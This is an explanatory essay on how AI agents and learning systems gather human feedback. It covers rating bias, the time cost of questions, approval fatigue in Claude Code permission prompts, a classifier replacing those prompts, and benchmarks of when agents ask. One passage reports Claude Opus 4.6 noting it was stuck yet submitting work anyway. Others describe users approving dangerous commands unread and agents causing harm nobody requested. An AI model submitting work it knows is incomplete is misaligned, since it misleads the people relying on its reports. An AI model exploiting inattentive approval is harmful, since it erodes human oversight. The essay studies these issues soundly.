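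However, the design favoured early advice. The researchers set the weight on human advice to fall steadily from 1 to 0 over the 30,000 episodes, so late advice counted for less even if it was just as good. By then the agents had also learned a lot from the score. An agent without a task reward couldn't make up for missing late advice in this way. People also can't comment early on behaviour the agent hasn't tried yet. The museum visitors, for instance, taught Mario to run before they taught him to collect mushrooms.

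The accuracy of feedback may matter more than the amount. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated a robot that learned to wipe a table with advice from a trainer, an agent that had already learned the task. They varied how often the trainer gave advice and how much of it was correct, each from 25% to 100%. More frequent advice made little difference. When all the advice was correct, the learner did much better than on its own, even if advised only a quarter of the time. When 75% was correct, it did no better than on its own, and more frequent advice made it slightly worse.

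In the table-wiping task, a single wrong move, such as reaching for an object while already holding another, could end the attempt with a penalty. Yu and colleagues found that mistakes did less harm in Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Agents learned faster with advice on just 1% of steps when that advice was correct 80% of the time. But when the trainer advised on every step and was right only half the time, the agents did worse than with no advice.

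An agent may therefore learn well from a quarter of the comments if they are accurate. But these simulations left out comments at random, whereas people choose when to comment. Simulated trainers can also give worse advice than people. In Pac-Man, agents learned more from the volunteers than from a program that had learned to play perfectly, because the program marked any move outside its own winning strategy as wrong, while the volunteers accepted several ways of winning.

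### Who still responds

Suppose an assistant has 900 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users rate it, its developer gets 9 positive and 10 negative ratings. About 53% of the ratings are negative, although only 10% of the users are dissatisfied. If the satisfied users then get used to the assistant and only 0.5% of them rate it, the expected share of negative ratings rises to 69%, even though nobody likes the assistant any less.

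An assistant trained on these ratings could lose habits that most people like. The same can happen with a single user. If she comments only when something annoys her, the agent's memory will contain her complaints but not what she was happy with, and the agent may drop some of the things she liked while trying to fix the complaints.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of bias by weighting each response by 1/p, where p is the probability that the person would respond. In the example, each positive rating counts 1/0.01 = 100 times and each negative rating 1/0.10 = 10 times. The 9 positive ratings then represent 900 users and the 10 negative ones represent 100, which gives the correct 10% dissatisfied.

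But the developer has to know p. If she wrongly believes that 3% of satisfied users leave ratings, the 9 positive ratings represent only 300 people, and she concludes that 25% of her users are dissatisfied. If she assumes that everyone is equally likely to respond, her estimate is 53% again.

She can't detect her mistake from the ratings. She would also expect 9 positive and 10 negative ratings if 1.8% of 500 satisfied users and 2% of 500 dissatisfied users responded. More ratings wouldn't help, because the proportions could be the same in either case, even with a million users.

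She could try to estimate p from what she knows about each user, such as how long they have used the assistant. This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users who are otherwise alike are equally likely to respond, which isn't true in the example. Weighting also can't recover the views of a group that never responds, such as people who have left. And when p is small, the weighted estimate is unstable. If p is 0.01, one accidental thumbs-up counts as 100 satisfied users.

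The developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users whether they are satisfied, provided nearly all of them answer. But this would take up the time of people who had chosen not to comment.

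## What questions cost the person who answers them

An agent could make up for lost comments by asking for feedback at moments it chooses, and any answer would show that somebody was still there. But many people stop commenting because it isn't worth the effort, and answering a question also takes time and thought and interrupts other work. Frequent questions can also annoy people, who may answer less carefully as more arrive.

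### Time, interruption and thought

Even a simple question takes several seconds to answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, which took them 142.1 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action. At that rate, an agent that asked 100 questions a day would take up about 13 minutes of its user's time.

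Another group of 35 participants first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then answered 10.9 questions on average, about 40% fewer, but their total time was only 9% lower, at 128.8 seconds, because setting the rules took about 31 seconds and each remaining question took about 9 seconds instead of 8. The uncertainty was large enough that the rules may have saved no time at all. They would probably save more over a longer period, since people set them only once.

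Yan's figures leave out most of the burden of interruption, because the participants had no other work to return to. A developer who does something else while a coding agent runs has to notice its question, remember what the agent was doing, answer, and then find her place in her own work again. If she doesn't notice the question, the agent waits. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that constant requests defeat the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

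Anthropic reports that business customers who let an automatic check handle most of Claude Code's requests shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Fewer interruptions may explain part of the difference, but the company doesn't describe a randomized comparison, and the customers who adopted the check may have been more productive anyway.

Some questions are also hard to answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the agent had asked for approval without giving the user enough information. One of the paper's examples is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the file could contain any code. To answer responsibly, the user would have to read the file.

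Even a clear description of an action isn't always enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. Suppose an agent asks to send a spreadsheet to a supplier. Whether this is safe may depend on what the agent copied into the spreadsheet an hour ago.

This may be why people can find agents both helpful and tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Most thought agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

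### A robot that asks questions

Annoyance is harder to measure than time. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) examines how people react to questions from Simon, a humanoid robot with a head and arms. In an earlier pilot study, *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz), Simon asked questions through gestures, which the researchers hoped would show the teacher what it was unsure about. In the main experiment, Simon asked its questions aloud.

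Each of 24 people taught Simon four concepts using coloured paper shapes. A "house", for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher placed one shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was a house, or asked it to guess. The 24 shapes on the table made 552 possible pairs.

Simon kept track of all the rules that best fitted the examples so far. To choose a question, it looked for a pair of shapes that split these rules as evenly as possible. If half the rules classified the pair as a house and half did not, either answer would eliminate half of them. Simon then asked the teacher to build this pair by swapping one of the shapes on the table. Letting the learner choose which examples to have labelled is called active learning.

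Everyone taught Simon in four modes, which differed in when it asked questions.

| Mode | When Simon asked | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Never | Enjoyed it least |
| Constant questions | After every labelled example | Found it easiest, but some felt bombarded or unimportant |
| Conditional questions | After an example that taught it nothing, or when over 80% of possible pairs would teach it nothing | Some found it balanced, others found the timing random |
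| Invited questions | When the teacher asked if it had any | Had the fewest complaints, though some found it slower or forgot to invite questions |

Asking questions helped Simon learn. Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule. In the three modes where it asked questions, Simon was more accurate and needed fewer examples, with no significant difference between the three. However, the questions didn't save a significant amount of teaching time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule.

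When participants had to choose between conditional and invited questions, two thirds chose invited questions. They liked controlling when Simon asked. Participants also rated who controlled the teaching, from 1 for themselves to 7 for Simon. Constant questions scored 4.46, close to equal control but significantly further towards Simon than any other mode.

These preferences are only rough evidence about the modes. Each mode always used the same concept, and some people judged how easy a mode was by how intuitive its concept seemed. The final choice referred to the two modes by their concepts, "alien" and "ice cream". Everyone also started with the mode without questions, so they had more practice by the time they tried the others.

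The researchers had told participants that they didn't have to do what Simon asked. Participants answered a larger share of questions in the mode where Simon asked them constantly, although the researchers had expected them to ignore more. This was partly because the other modes produced more pointless questions. Simon could ask for only one shape to be changed at a time, so it sometimes had to ask about an intermediate pair that it could already classify. Participants often noticed this and refused. But they were more likely to refuse useful questions in the constant mode.

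*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of how people interact with learning systems, argues from this experiment that active learning wrongly treats people as "oracles" who supply a label whenever the learner requests one. This may work with people who are paid to label data, but Simon's teachers had wanted to teach. According to the review, they found the constant questions annoying, and some said they had "turned their brain off" or lost track of what they were teaching. The review cites similar findings from a film recommendation system.

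The original results are less negative than the review suggests. People enjoyed all three modes with questions more than the one without, and in those modes they judged more accurately how much Simon had learned. So the evidence against asking questions constantly is much stronger than the evidence against asking them at all.

One participant found constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think". This may explain how being asked constantly could be the easiest mode and still leave people disengaged. The robot could also learn less, because a person who stops thinking about what it has learned may no longer come up with useful examples of her own.

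The experiment doesn't show how people would react after months of questions, or when they are busy. The participants' task was to teach Simon, whereas someone who asks an assistant to write an email wants the email. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that asks a user about tone, length and recipients even though she has already given her preferences. Each question takes only seconds to answer, but she has to answer it again for every email.

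### Approvals without much attention

Claude Code's permission prompts provide evidence on a much larger scale. Anthropic says they can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. In August 2026, it reported that users approved 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Users were evidently willing to say no to Claude Code, but they have different reasons to object to a plan than to a command. A user may reject a plan because she would prefer another approach or because it misses part of the job, and changing it at that stage can save a lot of work. She has little to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder. We therefore can't tell from the gap between 39% and 3% how carefully users read each kind of request.

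We also can't tell from the 97% approval rate whether people are paying attention. If 97 of every 100 requests were safe, a user who read them all and made no mistakes would approve 97%. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests were probably for safe, routine commands. To test whether people are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should reject.

Anthropic's test used 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company for what they were told was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if the tester approved it.

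Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people became less careful. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. They may have been used to approving such requests from earlier work, or may not have thought that a bad command mattered in a test.

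The second explanation is plausible because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had no personal files to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. It doesn't explain how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command. If testers who approved everything also got through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among those who saw the command late. Some of the drop from 17% to 5% would then be due to differences between the testers in each group.

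If the figures are roughly right, the agent learns very little from an approval. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and a user rejects 3% of the safe ones. The table shows the probability that a request she approved is dangerous.

| Share of dangerous requests the user rejects | Chance that an approved request is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% |
| 17% | 0.86% |
| 5% | 0.98% |

Before the agent asks, a request has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A careful user's approval makes that chance about ten times smaller, but approval from a user who rejects only 5% of dangerous requests barely changes it. Both users would approve about 96% or 97% of all requests, so the agent couldn't easily tell them apart by counting their answers.

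### Evidence from outside Anthropic

After their 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 people who work in software about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate, since people were reporting on their own behaviour.

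The survey also suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem to need it. About 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Approving a routine command without reading it may therefore be a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if people can spot an unusual request at a glance. Most of Anthropic's testers didn't reject a clearly dangerous one.

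Wu and colleagues found that people who pay attention to one kind of request may not pay attention to another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough to make people read every prompt, but the survey can't show why. Developers who use agents most may hear about more incidents and also see more prompts.

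The survey itself shows how easily people can supply answers without much thought. Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a valid response to a questionnaire designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions. Of the rest, they discarded 251 because the respondents, some possibly bots, had finished too quickly.

People did better in Yan's experiment. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action rejected 59.6% of the seven. This may understate their attention, because 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have been happy for it to do. Excluding that call, they rejected 68%.

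The number of prompts can't alone explain the difference between Yan's results and Anthropic's, since Anthropic's testers did badly even early in a session. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "read recent bank transactions" instead of shell commands. They also saw an unrequested action about two times in five, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Someone who has just approved 40 harmless requests has less reason to expect the next one to be different.

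However, plain wording didn't make the answers consistent. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. Later, the group that set its own rules had to decide on 56 unrequested actions that its members had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, and others may have agreed because that was the easiest way to continue, but an agent that received only the approval couldn't distinguish between the two.

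How an agent asks a question can affect the quality of the answer. Amershi and colleagues describe two studies in which people labelled emails or recordings of physical activity. People labelled most accurately when the system showed them enough context and its own best guess, but not how uncertain it was. Reading this information takes time, so an agent may have to accept a slower answer to get a better one.

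### More answers but less information

When people stop volunteering feedback, an agent's designers can see the decline, perhaps from 50 comments in the first week to five in the tenth. Requested feedback can lose its value without any drop in the number of responses. If an agent can't continue until the user clicks a button, she will keep clicking for as long as she wants the job done, even if she has stopped reading the questions. The agent might receive 500 approvals in both weeks but learn much less from those in the tenth.

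For some learning algorithms, careless answers are worse than silence. TAMER skips a step if the trainer says nothing, but it would learn from an approval she gave without reading the request. Similarly, if a user approves 20 file deletions because she is in a hurry, an agent that saves her decisions as preferences may conclude that she doesn't mind it deleting files. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

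People can often turn the questions off, so the number of answers can fall too. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. In 80 of the incidents described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. An agent that asks too often about harmless actions may therefore lose the chance to ask about a dangerous one.

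## Asking for feedback only when it is needed

An agent can avoid wasting people's time by asking only when the value of information, which is the improvement in results that an answer should bring on average, outweighs the burden of the question. Suppose a coding agent has to save a report in one of two formats, and its guess is 90% likely to be right. A wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time per report, and answering a question takes her 2 minutes. If she wants only one report, guessing wastes 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. If the agent will use the same format for 20 reports, guessing wastes 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20 minutes on average, so it should ask.

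The agent is equally sure of its guess in both cases, so a rule based only on confidence can't distinguish them. An agent that asked whenever it was less than 95% sure would waste her time by asking about the single report, and one that asked only when it was less than 85% sure would guess for all 20.

The 20-minute figure holds only if she never corrects a wrong guess. If she complained after the first bad report, she would again lose about 1 minute on average when the agent guesses, plus the time to complain. Asking is therefore more useful once people have stopped volunteering corrections.

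### Careless answers

The rule also depends on how well people answer. The table shows the expected loss over the 20 reports, including 2 minutes for the question if the agent asks.

| What happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't ask | 20 minutes |
| The user always answers correctly | 2 minutes |
| She answers correctly 95% of the time | 12 minutes |
| She answers correctly 90% of the time | 22 minutes |
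| She answers correctly 80% of the time and the agent does what she says | 42 minutes |
| The agent proposes its guess and she approves 19 out of 20 wrong guesses | 21 minutes |

If she is right 90% of the time, her answer is no more reliable than the guess, and the question wastes 2 minutes. If she is right 80% of the time, the agent would do better to ignore her answer. In the last row, she never rejects a correct guess but catches only one wrong guess in twenty. Testers in Anthropic's study rejected dangerous commands at about that rate late in a session. A hurried answer may take her less than 2 minutes, but it is no more informative.

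### Estimating the value of a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent starts with a list of things the user might want. For each possibility θ, a language model estimates a probability b(θ). U(θ,a) is how good action a would be for a user who wants θ. If the agent acts immediately, the best it can expect is

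V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ,a)

For each question q, the model then predicts how likely each answer y is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer. Calling the new probabilities b_y, the value of the question is

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

In the example with 20 reports, V(b) is −20 minutes and a correct answer would raise it to 0, so the question is worth 20 minutes. The agent subtracts each question's cost from its value, asks the question with the highest result, and repeats this until no result is positive.

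Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In the other tasks, it chose a flight or shopped online. The procedure did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned alternatives, such as confidence thresholds, separately for each condition.

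The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the guessing task with Gemini, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. This fits the paper's finding that the model's probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves and gave every question the same one, but a tenth question probably annoys a person more than the first.

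### Questions that people can answer

Some questions look valuable but are nearly impossible to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Suppose it shows her one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1, and asks which she prefers. A correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but she can't see the difference between the two movements.

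Bıyık and colleagues therefore choose questions by

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Both are measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. If the robot has no idea which of two nearly identical movements she will choose, its uncertainty is 1 bit. But she is guessing too, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the robot instead shows her one slow movement and one fast one, it still can't predict her choice, but she picks the one she prefers 95% of the time, whichever that is. Her uncertainty is then 0.29 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

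The researchers compared choosing questions by information gain with volume removal, a popular method that chooses questions whose answers rule out the most possibilities. They proved that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under volume removal, although the robot learns nothing from the answer. In simulations of four tasks, robots learned faster with questions chosen by information gain.

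The researchers also tested the questions on people. Fifteen people taught a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve taught a real robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The researchers did not make this comparison for the real arm.

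The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's information gain, and stops asking when even the best question scores below zero. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this is the optimal time to stop, because each answer leaves less to learn. If the best question brings 0.3 bits now and carries a penalty equivalent to 0.4 bits, the robot can't expect a net gain from asking ten more.

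However, someone has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the owner's time is worth, and the researchers tested the stopping rule only with simulated users. The rule also counts information that makes no practical difference, so the robot might ask exactly how much the owner prefers slow movements to medium ones, even if it would move slowly whatever she said.

### Paying to see the reward

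*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) instead values an answer by how much it increases future reward. In the simplest version of the problem, an agent chooses among several actions for a known number of rounds. Each action has a fixed average reward that the agent doesn't know. The agent collects a reward every round but sees it only if it pays a cost c. For example, the actions could be website layouts, with c as the cost of finding out whether a visitor liked the one she saw.

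The best strategy is to ask for feedback for a number of rounds and then never ask again. If an agent decides not to ask in one round, it enters the next with the same information and less time to benefit from learning more, so asking can only have become less worthwhile.

Working out when to stop asking for feedback is harder. Suppose that after ten observations of each action, action A has averaged 0.7 and action B 0.5, and no reward can exceed 1. Even if B's next reward is 1, its average rises only to 0.55. The next observation can't change the agent's choice of A, so an agent that considers one observation at a time gives it no value and stops asking. But seven rewards of 1 in a row would put B ahead, which could matter a great deal with 10,000 rounds left.

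Krueger and colleagues' solution is to estimate m, the number of observations it would take for the second-best action to catch up with the best. The agent also estimates R, the reward it would lose on average by committing to the current favourite for all remaining rounds. It pays for another observation if

c × m < α × R

where α is an adjustable number. Suppose c is 2, m is 7 and α is 1, so finding out would cost 14. If R is 100, the agent keeps paying. With a tenth as many rounds left, R is about 10 and it stops.

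In tests of 10,000 rounds with costs of 2 and 50, this method never quite beat the best alternative but was more reliable across both. Calculating the exact answer is possible for simple rewards but takes far too long in practice.

Bıyık and colleagues' rule for when to stop asking works one question at a time because it measures the information in an answer, which can be useful by that measure even if it doesn't change what the robot does. If answers are valued only for improving actions, several together may be worth having even when the first alone is worth nothing. Dong and colleagues' procedure values answers this way while considering only the next question, so it could stop too early. When questions carried a high penalty, though, its main problem seems to have been asking too much.

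Krueger and colleagues also considered tasks with many steps. An agent doesn't need to know the reward for something it can't avoid, such as the starting position in chess. On a path that forks only at the end, it should ask only about the two endpoints. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a path that forks at the start, where every reward matters to the first choice.

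In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, algorithms that valued each reward separately did well on the path with the late fork, but asked too often on a simple chain of states. An agent on the chain did remarkably well by never asking when questions carried a large penalty. The researchers acknowledge that these tests were too limited to show how good the algorithms are.

### When paying isn't enough

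People aren't always there to answer an agent's requests for feedback. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes tasks in which every action earns a reward but the agent can't always see it. For example, a household robot's reward could be how pleased its owner is with the cleaning, but she can tell the robot only when she is at home.

In this framework, a monitor controls whether the agent sees its reward. At each step, the agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward is hidden, not zero. The agent can take actions that affect what it will see later, and these can carry a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), which develops the framework, gives an example in which the agent has to reach and push a button before it can see certain rewards. Pushing the button is a bad move in itself, but the agent can't learn the best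 behaviour without it. The household robot could similarly leave a job it is unsure about until the evening, when its owner can watch.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts monitored tasks with Krueger and colleagues' problem, where the agent can always see the reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored task, whether the agent sees the reward can depend partly on chance, much as a user may or may not reply to a message. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes how the agent can also learn to predict hidden rewards from the ones it has seen. But if no reward is ever visible, the problem is "hopeless".

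Another approach is to fix the number of questions in advance. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), a method for robots that learn by imitating people, limits how often the robot requests help and bases the requests on how new and how risky a situation is. A simple way to keep to such a limit is to score every situation and ask only when the score is in, say, the top 5% of recent scores.

A budget protects people from too many questions without requiring anyone to estimate what their time is worth. But the right number of questions varies. A robot that asks about the top 5% of cases will ask unnecessary questions in an easy week and too few in the week its owner moves house.

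### Whether language-model agents ask when they should

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents ask for details they can't work out themselves. They removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races no longer defined "quick". The agents could ask a language model playing the part of a person, which supplied a detail only if a question targeted it.

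The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts, both when it had all the details and when it could ask for missing ones. It also shows the percentage of missing details that each agent obtained by asking.

| Model | Database: details provided | Database: had to ask | Database: details obtained | Software: details provided | Software: had to ask | Software: details obtained |
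|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

The agents missed many of the details they needed, and between 43% and 74% of the questions they asked were irrelevant. The success rates were low partly because the benchmark required agents to obtain every missing detail. If an agent has a 61% chance of obtaining each of four details, it gets all four only 14% of the time. In everyday work, where a request may lack just one detail, the same agent would do much better. Newer models may also ask better questions.

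Agents can ask too much as well as too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model reviewed the questions that agents asked on long tasks with missing information. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, and that Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs.

Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) varied when agents received missing information. Information about the goal helped mainly in the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs, such as which file to use, could still help until about halfway. In 300 sessions where agents decided when to ask, they asked about goals far too late, and one leading model never asked.

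What an agent asks about may matter more than how many questions it asks. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked when a task's constraints were unclear, such as which records they could open. An agent that guesses wrong about a constraint may complete the task in a way the user would have forbidden.

Some newer systems choose their questions better. *CONTRA* (2026) generates many possible questions about a programming task, then tests whether different answers would change how the program behaves. This is close to the value-of-information rule, since an answer that wouldn't change the program has no value. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that are relevant and that users can answer. Agents using this model succeeded on 36.8% of software tasks, about as many as with GPT-5's questions, but the model asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for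 GPT-5. *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and correctly decided whether to ask on 84% of all requests, vague and clear.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus at the end for the share of missing details it had found. Even without the bonus, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped on software tasks. The point values reflect an arbitrary choice about how much a person's time matters, however, and a developer whose users are busier would want a larger penalty.

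### Claude Code's automatic check

Claude Code, a widely used product, asks users fewer questions because an automatic check replaces most of its approval prompts. The check is a separate program, called a classifier, that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's working environment. It lets other actions go ahead without asking the user.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code can try a safer way or ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something it shouldn't, or that the classifier is wrongly blocking something the user wants, and the user can settle which it is.

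Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester study, far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that it allowed. The company also analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approvals involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker because users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two modes for different jobs.

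At Gusto, a company that uses the check, about 10% of sessions had at least one blocked action. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier blocks safe actions, so it's unclear how many unnecessary questions remain.

The check follows part of the value-of-information rule, because it reserves the user's attention for actions where a mistake could be serious, but it isn't meant to reveal what she prefers. If a coding agent picks a library she dislikes, the choice can be undone, so there is no reason for the classifier to intervene. She also makes fewer decisions than before, so the agent gets even less feedback about her tastes. When the classifier misses a dangerous command, as it did 11% of the time in the tester study, the agent doesn't ask her about it.

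### When an agent doesn't know that it should ask

The value-of-information rule fails if an agent is too confident. Suppose the agent that saves 20 reports estimates that its guess is 99.5% likely to be right, when the real figure is 70%. It calculates an expected loss of 1 minute of the user's time, so it doesn't ask, but the real expected loss is 60 minutes.

Trinh and colleagues found that GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked from wrong assumptions. In 45% of one group of its failures on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better confidence estimates might help the GPT models, but an agent that has already recognised a problem also needs to act on it.

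Krueger and colleagues' proof that an agent should eventually stop asking permanently relies on average rewards that never change. A user's preferences can change, so an agent should become less sure of an old answer over time. If the chance that the user has changed her mind rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it reaches 1% after ten weeks. The expected loss over the next 20 reports is then 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2 minutes, and after any further delay it would be worth asking again.

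An agent may also overlook a preference that matters to the user. An assistant that books flights might consider only the user's preferences about price, departure time and number of stops. If she refuses to fly with a particular airline, no question about those preferences will reveal this, however carefully the assistant calculates the value of asking it.

The agent can catch some of these errors by occasionally asking about work it believes is fine. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a month, 5% of them are wrong in a way it can't recognise, and it asks the user to review 20 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 60 reviews, the chance would be 95%.

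Random checks also avoid the problem of weighting volunteered feedback, because the agent knows how likely it was to ask. If it asks about every uncertain decision and a random 2% of the rest, each answer about the rest can represent 50 of those decisions. This works only if the user answers nearly every check and reads what she is checking. She will also find nothing wrong in most checks, which may tempt her to stop reading them.

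An agent can take up less of a person's time by asking several questions together. If, for example, each interruption takes 1.5 minutes and each answer takes another half a minute, five questions take 10 minutes when asked separately and 4 minutes when asked together.

But an agent can't always save up its questions or ask them all at the start. If it waits to ask about the goal, it may do much of the job wrongly before it gets an answer. It may not know what else to ask until it has looked at the files. When Trinh and colleagues stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from exploring the databases, the share of missing details it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. It would make sense for an agent to ask about the goal straight away, look at the files, and then ask its remaining questions together.

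A question also takes less of the user's time at a natural break, such as when she has just finished a job or come back to check on the agent. If this reduces the time from 2 minutes to half a minute, even the question about a single report is worth asking, since a guess would lose her 1 minute on average. None of the experiments with language-model agents described here measured how much time or patience a well-timed question saves people.

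### How often to ask as an agent improves

Under the value-of-information rule, an agent should ask less as it becomes surer of its choices. But feedback can also change what an agent practises, and so how well it learns. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) studied this in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned to reach a target. The five tasks used two robots, with two to seven moving joints.

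A simulated teacher checked between 0% and 99% of the arm's movements, chosen at random. If a movement had taken the hand farther from the target, the arm undid it and tried another. The researchers trained 20 agents for each task and each frequency of checking, then tested them without the teacher.

The best checking frequency depended on the task and changed during training. For a robot with four moving joints, checking 99% of movements reduced the early failure rate by about 50 percentage points compared with no checking, but the lowest failure rate over the whole of training was about 3 points higher. For a robot with two moving joints, checking 99% of movements raised the early failure rate by 11 points, but the lowest rate was about 4 points lower.

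Harnack and colleagues suggest that too much checking can make training too easy. If the teacher undoes nearly every mistake, the arm rarely practises recovering from a bad position, which it will need to do once the teacher has gone.

They then tried changing the frequency during training on the second of these tasks. The teacher checked nothing at first, then half the movements, then 99%. These agents learned quickly early on, kept improving later, and did better overall than agents with a fixed frequency. But the researchers knew from their earlier tests when each frequency worked best. With a new task, a designer would have to guess or run many trials.

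In four of the five tasks, high feedback frequencies eventually gave the best or nearly the best results. The arms therefore often benefited from frequent feedback late in training, when people tend to give less. However, the teacher was simulated, so extra checks took up no one's time. It also checked movements at random, whether or not the arm was likely to be wrong. With a human teacher, extra checks would have to improve the arm's performance enough to justify her time.

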